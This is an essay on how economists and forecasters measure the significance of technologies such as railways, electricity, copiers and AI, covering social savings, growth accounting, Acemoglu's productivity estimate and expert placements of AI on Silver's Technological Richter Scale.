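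Bekar and colleagues reply that the theory allows a narrow invention to be important, and that the felt-tipped pen doesn't qualify as a general-purpose technology because it has many close substitutes. This excludes the pen but concedes a good deal to Field, who wanted economists to ask how much worse off people would be without a technology. Asking whether it has close substitutes amounts to the same question. The availability of substitutes is also a better guide to how much a technology matters than its number of uses.

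One argument for comparing the histories of different general-purpose technologies is that every theory ignores differences, just as economists talk about monopolies although no two are the same. This is reasonable for models of growth but less reassuring for forecasting, because the differences between electricity and AI may determine whether AI's effects are delayed by five years or forty.

Another difficulty is that scholars usually recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Bekar and colleagues say the electronic computer clearly wasn't one in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, but there is no obvious date when it became one. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right features, but engineers have not made them efficient enough to spread. Researchers have also proposed 3D printing and carbon nanotubes as general-purpose technologies, so far without much sign of an economic revolution.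 DeSantis (2024), in *Is AI a General Purpose Technology?*, notes that most research on the subject examines technologies that have already had a large effect.

The technologies on the list of general-purpose technologies all transformed something, because otherwise nobody would have listed them. If we add AI to the list and predict that it will transform the economy as the others did, we have assumed what we wanted to find out. In 1995 we could have used the same argument to predict, wrongly, that fuel cells would transform the economy.

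*Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) argues that AI is a large technical system rather than a general-purpose technology. A large technical system is infrastructure, such as a telephone network, whose many parts have to develop together. An AI product needs algorithms, computing power, data and a well-defined problem, and each of these comes from a different set of suppliers under different rules. Customers' needs also differ. Makers of self-driving cars need low-power chips, while drug companies need medical data and algorithms that can explain their results. Because the parts depend on each other, improving one may achieve nothing until the others catch up.

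On this view, the delays come mainly from supply. Factory owners in 1900 could buy motors but were slow to rearrange their buildings, whereas AI companies have had to find data, chips and skilled staff before they had anything worth selling. This account fits AI in 2021 quite well. Today anyone with an internet connection can use a capable model within minutes, so the time users take to reorganise their work seems at least as important a cause of delay, though chips and data centres still limit how much AI the world can run.

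Large technical systems and general-purpose technologies also overlap more than Vannuccini and Prytkova allow. Electricity is a clear example of a large technical system, since it was useless without generators, transformers, wires and meters, and it is also on everyone's list of general-purpose technologies. Bekar and colleagues describe such technologies as evolving bundles of knowledge rather than single devices. Calling AI a system is a good reason to watch the supply of chips and power, but not to drop the three tests.

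### AI on the three tests

AI passes the test of continuing improvement most easily. Researchers keep having to write harder examinations as AI systems match people on one task after another, up to competition-level mathematics, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen rapidly. In 2021, Vannuccini and Prytkova thought people overestimated AI's progress because it came in bursts and only in tasks such as recognising patterns. That judgement is now out of date, since AI systems can translate, analyse data and write software. But steam and electricity went on improving for a century, and nobody yet knows whether the present kind of AI will do the same.

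AI partly meets the criterion of pervasiveness. Vannuccini and Prytkova used a US Census Bureau survey of about 4.6 million firms, in which only 2.8% were using or even testing machine learning in 2017, the highest figure for any kind of AI in the survey. In 2019, jobs requiring AI skills made up 2.4% of advertised posts in the American information sector and 0.1% in construction. The Census Bureau now asks businesses about AI as a whole, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share using it had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. The old and new surveys asked different questions, so we can't compare the figures exactly, but the increase since 2017 is far too large for the wording to explain.

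These figures count firms, so they can overstate how much a technology is used. A company counts as a user if one department drafts its letters with a chatbot. The 50% figure for electric motors in 1919 was their share of all the power that factories used. An equivalent measure for AI, such as the share of all working hours that depend on it, would surely be lower than 22%. Bekar and colleagues distinguish a technology with many uses from one that is widely used. AI clearly has many uses, but around four-fifths of American firms still told the Census Bureau that they did not use it.

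Studies of task exposure suggest there is room for much more. Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues estimated in 2023 that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. A task counted if a model, or software built on one, could halve the time it took without loss of quality. But these estimates are judgements about what is possible, made by people and an AI model reading job descriptions. A similar study of American factories in 1890 would have correctly found that electric motors could drive almost every machine in them, decades before they did.

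AI has not yet been shown to prompt further inventions in the industries that use it, though there are promising signs. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) asks whether generative AI is a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. Light bulbs raised productivity growth only while people were installing them. Similarly, if AI makes the economy 10% more productive over ten years and does nothing else, annual growth is about one percentage point higher for that decade and then returns to its old rate. A dynamo keeps prompting new products, and a microscope makes research itself more productive, so both can raise growth for much longer.

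Experiments have found that generative AI speeds up writing, programming and customer support, but a technology like the light bulb could produce such gains too. Evidence that AI resembles the microscope comes mainly from science, where AI systems predict the shapes of proteins and help to search for drugs and materials. A 2020 study of deep learning in the health sciences, cited by Vannuccini and Prytkova, found that it still assisted researchers rather than making discoveries automatically. AI has become much more capable since then, so this finding is a weak guide to what it does in laboratories today.

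Patents give some support to the comparison between AI and the dynamo. DeSantis cites a 2019 study by Iain Cockburn and colleagues, which found that AI-related patents spread substantially over two decades, into fields as different as structural biology, transport and imaging. The third test requires this kind of spread. But a patent is only a claim to an invention, and companies file many that they never use. They also have an incentive to mention AI when investors are keen on it. More convincing evidence would be products in farming, banking or medicine that people pay for and that nobody could have made without AI. DeSantis concludes that AI is a general-purpose technology but acknowledges that researchers have not reached a consensus.

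AI does worst on the added requirement that a technology have no close substitutes. Vannuccini and Prytkova argued that firms could go back to older software or to people, and most firms still could, at some expense. But electricity would also have failed this requirement in 1900, when a factory owner could go back to steam and a householder to gas. It became indispensable later, once people had built things that could not run on anything else.

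## Measuring a technology against a world without it

A factory owner who lost his electricity in 1900 could have gone back to steam, and the extra cost of doing so is a fair measure of what electricity was worth to him that year. In the early 1960s the economic historian Robert Fogel turned this idea, the social saving, into a formula:

social saving = (old cost per unit − new cost per unit) × quantity used after the invention

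In *Social savings*, Leunig (2010) gives the example of an invention that lets a million people buy something for $8 instead of $10. The social saving is $2 million. Economists usually report this saving as a share of national income.

### The copier in round numbers

Americans made about 10 billion copies in 1964, at roughly 4 cents each. If the alternative was a typist at 20 cents a page, the social saving was $0.16 × 10 billion = $1.6 billion, or about 0.2% of American output, which was around $700 billion. If the alternative was an older machine that needed treated paper, at 5 cents a page, the saving was $100 million, or little more than 0.01% of output. The choice of alternative changes the answer sixteenfold, and neither alternative is right for every page.

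The typist figure is also too high because offices would not have ordered 10 billion pages at 20 cents. If they would have ordered 1 billion, and demand rose steadily as the price fell, they save the full 16 cents a page on that first billion, or $160 million. The other 9 billion copies were worth between 4 and 20 cents each to the people who made them, so the average gain is 8 cents a copy, or $720 million. The total is $880 million, just over half of the original $1.6 billion. This is the gain in consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. The social saving is normally an upper limit on this gain.

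### Fogel's railways

Fogel applied his method to the American railways of 1890. He asked what it would have cost to ship the same goods between the same places without railways.

For long-distance trade in farm products, Fogel studied shipments of wheat, corn, beef and pork on 30 of the 825 possible routes from the Midwest to the East and South. He compared the costs of rail and water transport, adding expenses that water rates left out, such as those caused by lost cargoes, extra wagon trips and the months when canals froze. The social saving came to just 0.6% of national output, according to economic historian Lance Davis's review of his 1964 book.

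On shorter trips from farm to market, the railway mostly replaced wagons, which were far more expensive than boats. But without railways, people would have built more canals. Fogel studied detailed maps and concluded that 37 more canals, totaling 5,000 miles, would have been worth digging. Allowing for these canals and better roads reduced his estimate of the railway's saving on short-distance farm freight from 2.8% of output to 1.2%. Even without that adjustment, he estimated that railways saved at most 4.7% of output on all freight.

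Historians had thought the railways were indispensable. Leunig quotes one who wrote that their influence "can hardly be over emphasised", and the economist Walt Rostow called them "decisive" in starting America's sustained growth. Fogel had expected to confirm this view. Many historians also disliked his method, because they thought imagining a past without railways was "almost science fiction", as Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?* puts it. But calling the railway indispensable is also a claim about a world without it, and Fogel at least made his claim in a form his critics could check.

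Davis says that without railways, Americans would not have reached the income per head of 1 January 1890 until 31 March of that year. This three-month delay looks too short. If income per head grew by about 2% a year, making up a 4.7% loss would take well over two years. A three-month delay fits only the 0.6% figure for long-distance farm freight.

The result depended heavily on canals. Fogel calculated that the railways would have been worth more than a third of national income if wagons had been the only alternative. Another economic historian, Albert Fishlow, found that the main trunk lines, though the busiest, accounted for only 8% of the total social saving, because they tended to follow routes that already had good water transport.

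### Objections to the 4.7%

The most basic objection, as in the copier example, is that farmers would have shipped less without railways. Some farms existed only because a railway ran nearby, and no farmer would have paid a wagon driver more than the crop was worth. Fogel later accepted that he should have allowed for this. If demand falls in proportion as the price rises, his figure for farm freight drops by 28%.

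The error grows as the price falls further. With the same kind of demand, Leunig calculates that the true gain is 95% of the social saving when the price falls by 10%, 69% when it falls by 50% and 26% when it falls by 90%. So the method is accurate enough for small improvements but greatly overstates the gain from the major inventions that people most want to measure.

This objection implies that Fogel's estimate is too high, but others imply that it is too low. Cheap transport let firms grow large and efficient, and those gains don't appear in a freight bill. Leunig's example is Sears, whose 786-page mail-order catalogue of 1897 depended on fast, reliable deliveries. Paul David suggested that such effects could make the true benefit ten times the social saving, though he didn't name any industries where this had happened. *Social Savings as a Measure of the Contribution of a New Technology*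 (Crafts, 2004) cites simulations in which they increase the social saving by up to 50%.

In a 2019 working paper, Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg made a much higher estimate, calculating that American output in 1890 would have been 24.8% lower without railways, as ITIF (2020) reports. They differ from Fogel mainly in how they think markets worked. In a perfectly competitive economy, a firm that buys another dollar's worth of labour and materials gets about a dollar's worth of extra output, so society gains little when the firm expands. In their model, many firms got much more than a dollar, but obstacles such as a shortage of credit had kept them small. The railway helped those firms to grow, and the whole difference between the value of their extra output and the cost of the extra labour and materials counts as a gain.

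Fishlow, who used Fogel's method, thought the true figure for freight was at least 10%. So capable economists have valued the same railways in the same year at 5%, 10% and 25% of output. Fogel's number is still a reasonable upper limit on the direct saving in freight costs, but a poor one on the significance of railways, since it excludes passengers, the growth of large firms and the move from farming to industry.

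The table shows some other results. The Mexican figure comes from Crafts and the rest from Leunig.

| Technology | Place and year | Social saving as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engines | Britain, 1800 | 0.2% |
| Production line for the Ford Model T | United States, 1916 | About 1% |
| Cinema | United States, 1938 | 2.3% |
| Railway freight | United States, 1890 | 4.7% |
| Railway freight | Mexico, 1910 | 31.5% |

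The estimate for cinema is more than ten times the one for steam, but steam engines were still rare in 1800 and the scholars made different assumptions, so the ratio doesn't measure their relative importance. The gap between the United States and Mexico is more informative. Railways were worth much more in Mexico because it had few canals.

### Edgerton on use and substitutes

The historian David Edgerton applies similar reasoning to technology in general in *The Shock of the Old* (2006). He complains that most histories of technology are histories of invention, which follow a device through its early years and stop once it is common. Edgerton looks instead at what people use, including corrugated iron, bicycles and horses. The German army used more horses in the Second World War than in the First.

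But Edgerton, like Fogel, doesn't think use alone makes a technology significant. One also has to ask what people would otherwise have used, and how much worse it would have been. Fogel pointed out that a railway only slightly cheaper than a canal could have taken all the traffic while adding almost nothing to national income. Edgerton's harshest example is Germany's V-2 rocket, an impressive feat of engineering that killed more people in production, mostly forced labourers, than in attacks. The same resources would have bought many ordinary aircraft.

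Comparing a technology with a world without it helps people avoid overrating new devices, but the result changes over time, as it did for electricity, and AI is probably still at an early stage. For many of the questions people ask a chatbot, the alternative is a search engine and another ten minutes, so the benefit is the ten minutes saved, not the full value of the answer. For someone who can't afford a lawyer or a second medical opinion, the alternative may be no advice at all.

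### Growth accounting

Nobody can say what the next-best alternative to a computer would cost. Growth accounting avoids this problem by dividing actual growth in output per worker into two parts. One part comes from giving each worker more equipment. The rest is growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

To find the contribution of one technology, economists add up three things:

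1. The growth of the technology's equipment, multiplied by that equipment's share of national income.
2. Productivity growth in the industries that make the technology, weighted by their size.
3. Any productivity gains that spill over to the industries that use it.

For example, the American stock of computer hardware grew by 35.9% a year in the late 1990s and earned 1.8% of national income. The first part of the sum for hardware is therefore 0.359 × 1.8 = 0.65 percentage points of growth a year.

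Nicholas Crafts used this method to compare three general-purpose technologies. The electricity figures below come from *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), and the others come from *The Contribution of New Technology to Economic Growth* (2010). The comparison is loose because the electricity figures measure growth in total output, while the others measure growth in output per worker.

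| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 alone | 0.98 |
| Computing and telecommunications, United States | 1973–1995 | 0.74 |
| | 1995–2000 | 1.84 |
| | 2000–2006 | 1.12 |

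Steam added almost nothing to output per worker for seventy years. Computing was already adding more each year before 1995 than steam ever did, so Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists had expected even more. By 2006, computing had raised output per worker by about as much in total as steam had over 150 years.

Most of electricity's contribution in the 1920s came from spillovers, as factories reorganised around electric motors. Without spillovers, the contribution would have been about 0.3 points a year. Spillovers are also the hardest part to measure, and Crafts includes none for computing. But statisticians adjust computer prices for rising quality, which nobody has done for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts reckons that without this adjustment, the early figure for computing would be close to electricity's for 1899–1929.

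Growth accounting tends to give a bigger number than social saving because it counts everything the technology's equipment earns. If nobody had invented the railway, investors would have put their money into something else and earned a return on that. Fogel's social saving method subtracts this return.

The methods can also give different results for who benefits. By growth accounting, information technology added 3.8 percentage points a year to Irish growth in the late 1990s, but the social saving was only about 0.4 points a year for most of the decade. Ireland exported most of the equipment it made, so buyers abroad got the benefit of falling prices. A country that makes AI chips could likewise have high growth figures without gaining the most from AI.

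### Acemoglu's estimate for AI

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu made a calculation for AI with much the same structure as Fogel's. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would affect by the average cost saving on that work. His inputs were:

1. AI could do or help with tasks that make up 19.9% of the economy. He took the list of tasks from the 2023 study by Eloundou and her colleagues.
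2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, so AI would affect 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI would reduce the labour cost of those tasks by 27%. This was the average from two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support.
4. Labour made up 53.5% of the cost of the tasks, so their total cost would fall by 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%.

The result is 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066. This means total factor productivity rises by 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then reduced this estimate to 0.53%, because he expected later gains to come from harder tasks, where it is less clear what a good answer looks like. Crafts estimates that computing added 0.28 percentage points a year through total factor productivity alone between 1973 and 1995.

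Acemoglu presented 0.66% as an upper limit, but whether it is one depends on his inputs, because his formula doesn't produce a ceiling the way Fogel's does. Fogel multiplied the saving by the quantity people used after the railways came. Acemoglu's weights describe the economy before AI, so they leave out the extra work that people will want once AI makes it cheap.

Other economists chose different inputs. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of formula with their own reading of the evidence and got between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. The median is about ten times Acemoglu's figure and close to the 0.75 points a year that Crafts estimates computing added through total factor productivity alone in the late 1990s. When Aghion and Bunel instead assumed that AI would match the productivity booms from electricity and computing, they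 got 0.8 to 1.3 points. Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points for the United States in an OECD paper the same year.

The next table changes Acemoglu's inputs one at a time. The new values are illustrative, not quotations from his critics.

| Inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 0.66% |
| Labour saving of 40% instead of 27% | 0.98% |
| 60% of the economy exposed to AI instead of 19.9% | 2.0% |
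| Firms use AI for 80% of exposed work instead of 23% | 2.3% |
| Both the 60% and the 80%, with the labour saving still 27% | 6.9% |
| All three changes | 10.3% |

A gain of 6.9% over ten years is about 0.67 points a year, almost exactly Aghion and Bunel's median. One can therefore get from the pessimistic estimate to the optimistic one without assuming that AI helps more with any given task. Most of the disagreement is about how much of the economy's work AI will affect within a decade.

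The 23% is the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs. It comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated when a firm would save money by building its own system to replace, for example, a baker's visual check of ingredients. Building such a system could be expensive, whereas a firm can now rent a language model for a few dollars a month. The figure is probably too low for office work, although the price of the model leaves out the cost of checking its answers and reorganising the firm around it. The list of exposed tasks is from 2023, and AI systems can do more now.

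The time saved on each task also matters, especially if the largest estimates are right. In November 2025 Anthropic estimated from a sample of conversations that its Claude models cut the time for a typical task by about 80%. If every firm adopted AI at that level over ten years, American labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. Two months later the company lowered this estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to allow for tasks that Claude gets wrong. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a large number, and it relied on Claude to estimate how long the tasks would have taken a person. The revision still shows how much an estimated gain can shrink after accounting for failures.

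### The productivity evidence of 2025 and 2026

Surveys of workers suggest that AI has already saved more time than Acemoglu's ten-year figure implies. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming reported in 2025 that American users of generative AI saved 5.4% of their working hours, or 1.4% of the hours of all workers, including those who didn't use it. They calculated that this could raise productivity by 1.1%.

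Workers are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, ran an experiment in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, pointed to a speed-up instead, though with wide uncertainty. Many developers would no longer agree to work without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. Their refusal is also a sign that they valued the tools, or had at least come to depend on them.

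Time saved may also never turn into output. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time, but the chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had affected neither productivity nor employment at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected, on average, that it would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, about twice Acemoglu's figure in less than a third of the time.

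National statistics are harder to interpret. Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that AI's effect had become visible, because American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He may be right, but productivity growth varies a lot from year to year, and statisticians often revise the figures. In December 2025, Kishtainy called AI's contribution so far "modest".

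This evidence is consistent with Acemoglu's view of the first few years but suggests his ten-year figure is too low. If the executives' forecast is even half right, the economy will reach 0.66% well before 2034. Much less evidence supports gains of one point or more a year, which would require AI to change a large share of all work and firms to turn the saved time into something they can sell. An early shortfall could also be the dip in the J-curve.

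### Free goods, politics and deaths

These methods all depend on prices, so they have trouble valuing things people get for free. Hulten and Nakamura, in *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet*, describe innovations that help consumers get more out of each dollar without raising output. Crafts cites an estimate that the internet was worth $50 a year to each American in 2005 by the usual calculation, but $2,500 when the value of users' time is included. Similarly, when a student gets free tutoring from a chatbot, the tutoring adds nothing to national output, and may reduce it if the student cancels a paid tutor.

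New products pose a related problem because they had no earlier price. *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras* (Crafts, 2003) cites an estimate that American consumers gained $111 billion from mobile phones in 1999. Growth accounting leaves out most of this kind of benefit.

The social saving barely reflects political effects. Copying the 7,000 pages of the Pentagon Papers cost a few hundred dollars at 4 cents a page. Retyping them would have taken 700 hours and cost $2,100 at $3 an hour. The social saving was therefore about $1,800, as it would have been for 7,000 pages of any other text.

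The formula also fails when the old technology couldn't do the job at any price. In 1924 the sixteen-year-old son of President Calvin Coolidge died of an infected blister, although his father could have paid for any treatment that existed. A few dollars' worth of antibiotics would probably have saved him. Analysts can value such lives separately. If AI helped to find a drug that prevented 10,000 American deaths a year, and each life were valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the benefit would be $100 billion a year, though measured output might barely change. Output might also barely change if a technology killed people, and it could even rise as hospitals treated the injured.

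Both methods also miss rare catastrophes, in this case because they look at what happened in a particular period. Suppose a technology adds 1% to output and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of wrecking the economy. The chance of getting through fifty years without a disaster is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, and if that happened, an economic historian would record a steady benefit. Only a calculation of expected impact would include the risk.

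### The social saving of the atomic bomb

This method can make even nuclear weapons look insignificant. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that 220 bombers with ordinary bombs could have done the damage at Hiroshima, and 125 the damage at Nagasaki. At a generous $100,000 a flight, these conventional raids would have cost $34.5 million, less than 0.02% of American output in 1945. The project to build the bomb cost about $2 billion, so by this measure it lost money. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since, so the measured saving in every later year is zero.

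Even if the bomb's main use is deterrence, its social saving measures only the effect on the defence budget. The Eisenhower administration favoured nuclear weapons in the 1950s partly because they were cheaper than a large standing army, and the money saved on soldiers' pay would count as a social saving. That figure would be the same whether the yearly chance of nuclear war was one in a million or one in two hundred, although at one in two hundred the weapons would kill more than a million people a year in expectation.

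## Ranking technologies on a single scale

Technologies can be ranked by an overall judgement that includes effects with no price. The statistician Nate Silver does this with the Technological Richter Scale in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. Measuring by costs alone would rate the atomic bomb as almost worthless, which few people would accept.

Silver borrows two features from the earthquake scale. He intends each level to be ten times the one below, and he expects inventions to become about ten times rarer at each level. The table summarises his levels, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in full.

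| Level | What belongs there | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
| 2 | An idea that someone carries out but never spreads | One family's way of brining a chicken |
| 3 | An idea that enters the official record | A patent or a prototype |
| 4 | An invention that somebody pays for | Any product that sells |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos, a leading brand of windscreen wipers |
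| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year, with some effects beyond its own field | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of its decade, with a measurable effect on daily life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
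| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking humanity's place as the dominant force on Earth |

Silver calls nuclear weapons "something of an odd case" because people protected by a superpower may hardly notice them day to day. He rates them 9 based on their expected value, since they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity.

If the end of humanity is a 10, it is ten times as large as a 9, so a 10% chance of it has the same expected impact as a certain 9. A yearly risk of 0.1%, which is within Hellman's range for a full-scale nuclear war, adds up to about 10% over a century. But a war that killed 5 billion people would still leave some 3 billion alive. Silver's 9 is defensible if one looks far ahead and counts the collapse of civilisation as a 10. Otherwise it looks a little high.

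### Where the copier belongs

Silver's examples do not include the office copier. The closest is probably the video recorder, because both machines let ordinary people make copies that had previously required a specialist, and both led to court cases over copyright. This comparison suggests a rating of about 6.8. A low 7 is also defensible, since the Xerox 914 was one of the leading inventions of the 1960s and changed the working day in almost every office. These ratings are judgements based on resemblance, and someone who thinks mainly of the paperwork could reasonably choose 6.3.

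Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, likes the scale but disputes several of the ratings. Silver puts the blockchain, the shared record-keeping system behind Bitcoin, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz ran a poll comparing the blockchain with various technologies rated 6, and the blockchain lost so heavily that he moved it down to a low 6 at best. He also cites an estimate from Anthropic's Claude that microwaves have saved $4.5 trillion worth of people's time, while all cryptocurrency had a market value of about $2 trillion.

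He is probably right about the order, but the two figures measure different things. The time microwaves save is a benefit to users, much like a social saving. Cryptocurrency's market value is the price investors put on an asset, and the share prices of Xerox and Cisco were poor guides to the value of copying and the internet.

Mowshowitz also thinks credit cards deserve more than a low 7, at least if debit cards are included, because smooth payments matter so much. When he polled his readers on the technologies rated 8, electricity easily beat cars and the internet. Polls like these can rank technologies, but they can't establish whether electricity is twice or twenty times as significant as the internet.

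### Mowshowitz's reading for AI

Mowshowitz was writing when GPT-4 was still OpenAI's leading generation of models. He thought an 8.0 was "already baked in" even if AI never improved beyond that, because people had barely begun to use what existed. He was also very confident about lower costs, better supporting software and other improvements, which brought his estimate to about 8.5. But only 45% of his readers agreed that the next generation of models would make AI at least as important as the internet.

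He finds it hard to imagine AI stopping at 9. He thinks AI that advanced would probably either be more intelligent than humans or help build something that was, and the result would be at least a 10. A sceptic can accept that AI might speed up AI research and still doubt this step, because the new systems would need chips, electricity and experiments that take time.

A 10 could also be wonderful or terrible. Silver's chart gives even odds, but Mowshowitz thinks the odds are against humanity because competition would push people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems. He would like optimists to say whether they expect AI to stay near 8 or expect a 10 to go well for humanity. Most of the optimistic arguments he hears support only the first claim.

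### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked a large group of people to place AI on Silver's scale. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts. According to the institute, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on policy. Twenty of those in industry work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it weights to represent the United States.

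In the summer of 2025 the panellists estimated the probability that AI would reach each level of "net impact on human society" by the end of 2040. They could choose only levels 5 to 10. The examples for level 9 were agriculture, the wheel and the Industrial Revolution, and the example for level 10 was the rise of humans. Nuclear weapons were not among the examples. The institute considers the question inherently subjective, so it will never score the answers, but it offered ten prizes of $200 for the most thoughtful explanations.

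On average, the experts gave a 63% chance that AI would reach at least level 8 and a 32% chance that it would reach at least level 9. The public gave 43% and 22%, and the superforecasters were in between. The experts gave a 15% chance that AI would end up at level 6 or below, which is roughly where the copier belongs.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the new figures. For the public, it gives only a mean level. All the means are for people who answered both times.

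| Forecast for 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of level 8 (spring 2026) | 35% | 34% | |
| Chance of level 9 (spring 2026) | 24% | 23% | |
| Chance of level 10 (spring 2026) | 11% | 8.5% | |
| Mean level, summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Mean level, spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

Among the experts who answered both times, the share who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8. Because each level is ten times the one below it, a rise of 0.2 in the mean level represents an increase by a factor of about 1.6, and the superforecasters' rise of 0.39 represents a factor of about 2.5.

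Individual forecasts were less stable than the averages. Between the two surveys, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. If each level is a factor of ten, about a quarter of participants changed their estimate of AI's impact by more than a factor of ten in nine months.

In their written explanations, many of those who chose high levels argued that AI is unique because it will add to human intelligence and eventually surpass it. They also tended to argue that progress in intelligence builds on itself, and many thought AI had already reached level 7. Those who chose low levels expected bottlenecks. One pointed out that a jam in the Suez Canal costs more when there is more shipping, and suggested that faster work elsewhere would likewise expose obstacles in the economy that nobody can see yet. Another asked how AI would deliver what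 people really want, such as better and cheaper healthcare.

Bottlenecks are a better argument against AI reaching a high level by 2040 than against it ever reaching one. Electricity is an 8 today, but it would not have seemed like one in 1899, when it lit 3% of American homes. A panellist who thinks AI is as important as electricity, and will spread as slowly, should rate it below 8 for 2040.

### Nearly fourteen electricities

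The experts' average forecast is often summed up as "AI will be like electricity", because level 8 has the highest probability and the mean is close to 8. Expected impact gives a very different picture. If we take one level-8 technology as the unit, level 9 is worth 10 units and level 10 is worth 100:

1. Level 8 contributes 0.35 × 1 = 0.35.
2. Level 9 contributes 0.24 × 10 = 2.4.
3. Level 10 contributes 0.11 × 100 = 11.

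The expected impact totals 13.75, equivalent to nearly 14 technologies as significant as electricity. The remaining 30% of the probability is on level 7 or below and adds at most 0.03. Level 10 accounts for 80% of the expected impact, although the experts give it only about a one-in-nine chance. The superforecasters' figures total 11.1, with 76% from level 10.

The mean level of 8.06 corresponds to an impact of only 1.15 units, about a twelfth of the expected impact, because averaging the levels treats every step as equal. Raising a forecast from 5 to 6 adds as much to the mean as raising it from 9 to 10, but the second change adds 10,000 times as much impact.

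For this reason, we can't calculate an expected impact for the public from its mean of 7.25. If the public put 75% on level 7 and 25% on level 8, the mean would be 7.25 and the expected impact about 0.3 units. If it instead put eleven-twelfths on level 7 and one-twelfth on level 10, the mean would still be 7.25, but the expected impact would be 8.4 units, about 26 times as much.

The experts' 11% probability for level 10 is an average. Every expert could have given 11%, or a tenth of them could have given 92% and the rest 2%. The group's average expected impact is the same in both cases, but in the second, a typical expert with the same probabilities for levels 8 and 9 would expect only 4.75 units. So we can't conclude from the average that most AI experts expect AI to have fourteen times the impact of electricity.

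The result also depends on how likely AI is to stop at level 9. If Mowshowitz is right that it rarely would, some of the 24% that experts assigned to level 9 belongs on level 10. Moving half of it raises the total from 13.75 to about 24.6.

### Do the tenfold steps mean anything?

All these totals assume that each level is ten times the last, which is how Silver defines the scale. The panel's question described it only as "roughly" logarithmic, so the experts may have had other ratios in mind, or no particular ratio. The table repeats the calculation with different ratios.

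| Size of each step | Expected impact, in level-8 technologies | Share from level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | About 2 | About half |
| 10 times | About 14 | 80% |
| 30 times | About 107 | 93% |

The total is clearly sensitive to the assumptions, but the importance of level 10 is less so. Level 10 still accounts for about half the expected impact when each step up the scale multiplies impact by only three.

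Even for earthquakes, the size of a step depends on what one measures. One step up means ten times as much ground movement but about 32 times as much energy. Seismologists can measure both with instruments, but no instrument measures a technology's effect on society, so the numbers on Silver's scale can only be as good as the judgments used to place technologies on it.

Taken literally, some of the placings are absurd. If Post-it notes are a 6.0 and electricity is an 8.0, a hundred inventions like the Post-it note would matter as much as electricity, and ten thousand would matter as much as AI taking control of the planet. Either the Post-it note belongs much lower or each step near the top is far more than a factor of ten. Larger steps at the top would make level 10 dominate the panel's forecast even more.

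The copier has a similar problem. A score of 6.8 would make it about a sixteenth as significant as electricity. Crafts's figures imply that electricity added about 17% to American output in the thirty years to 1929, while the social saving from copying in 1964 was at most 0.2% of output and possibly little more than 0.01%. On these figures, electricity was 85 to 1,200 times as valuable as copying, which would put the copier between 4.9 and 6.1. This is only a rough check, because growth accounting usually gives higher numbers than social saving and copying was still growing in 1964. But it suggests that people who rate technologies by their resemblance to others place them too close together on the scale.

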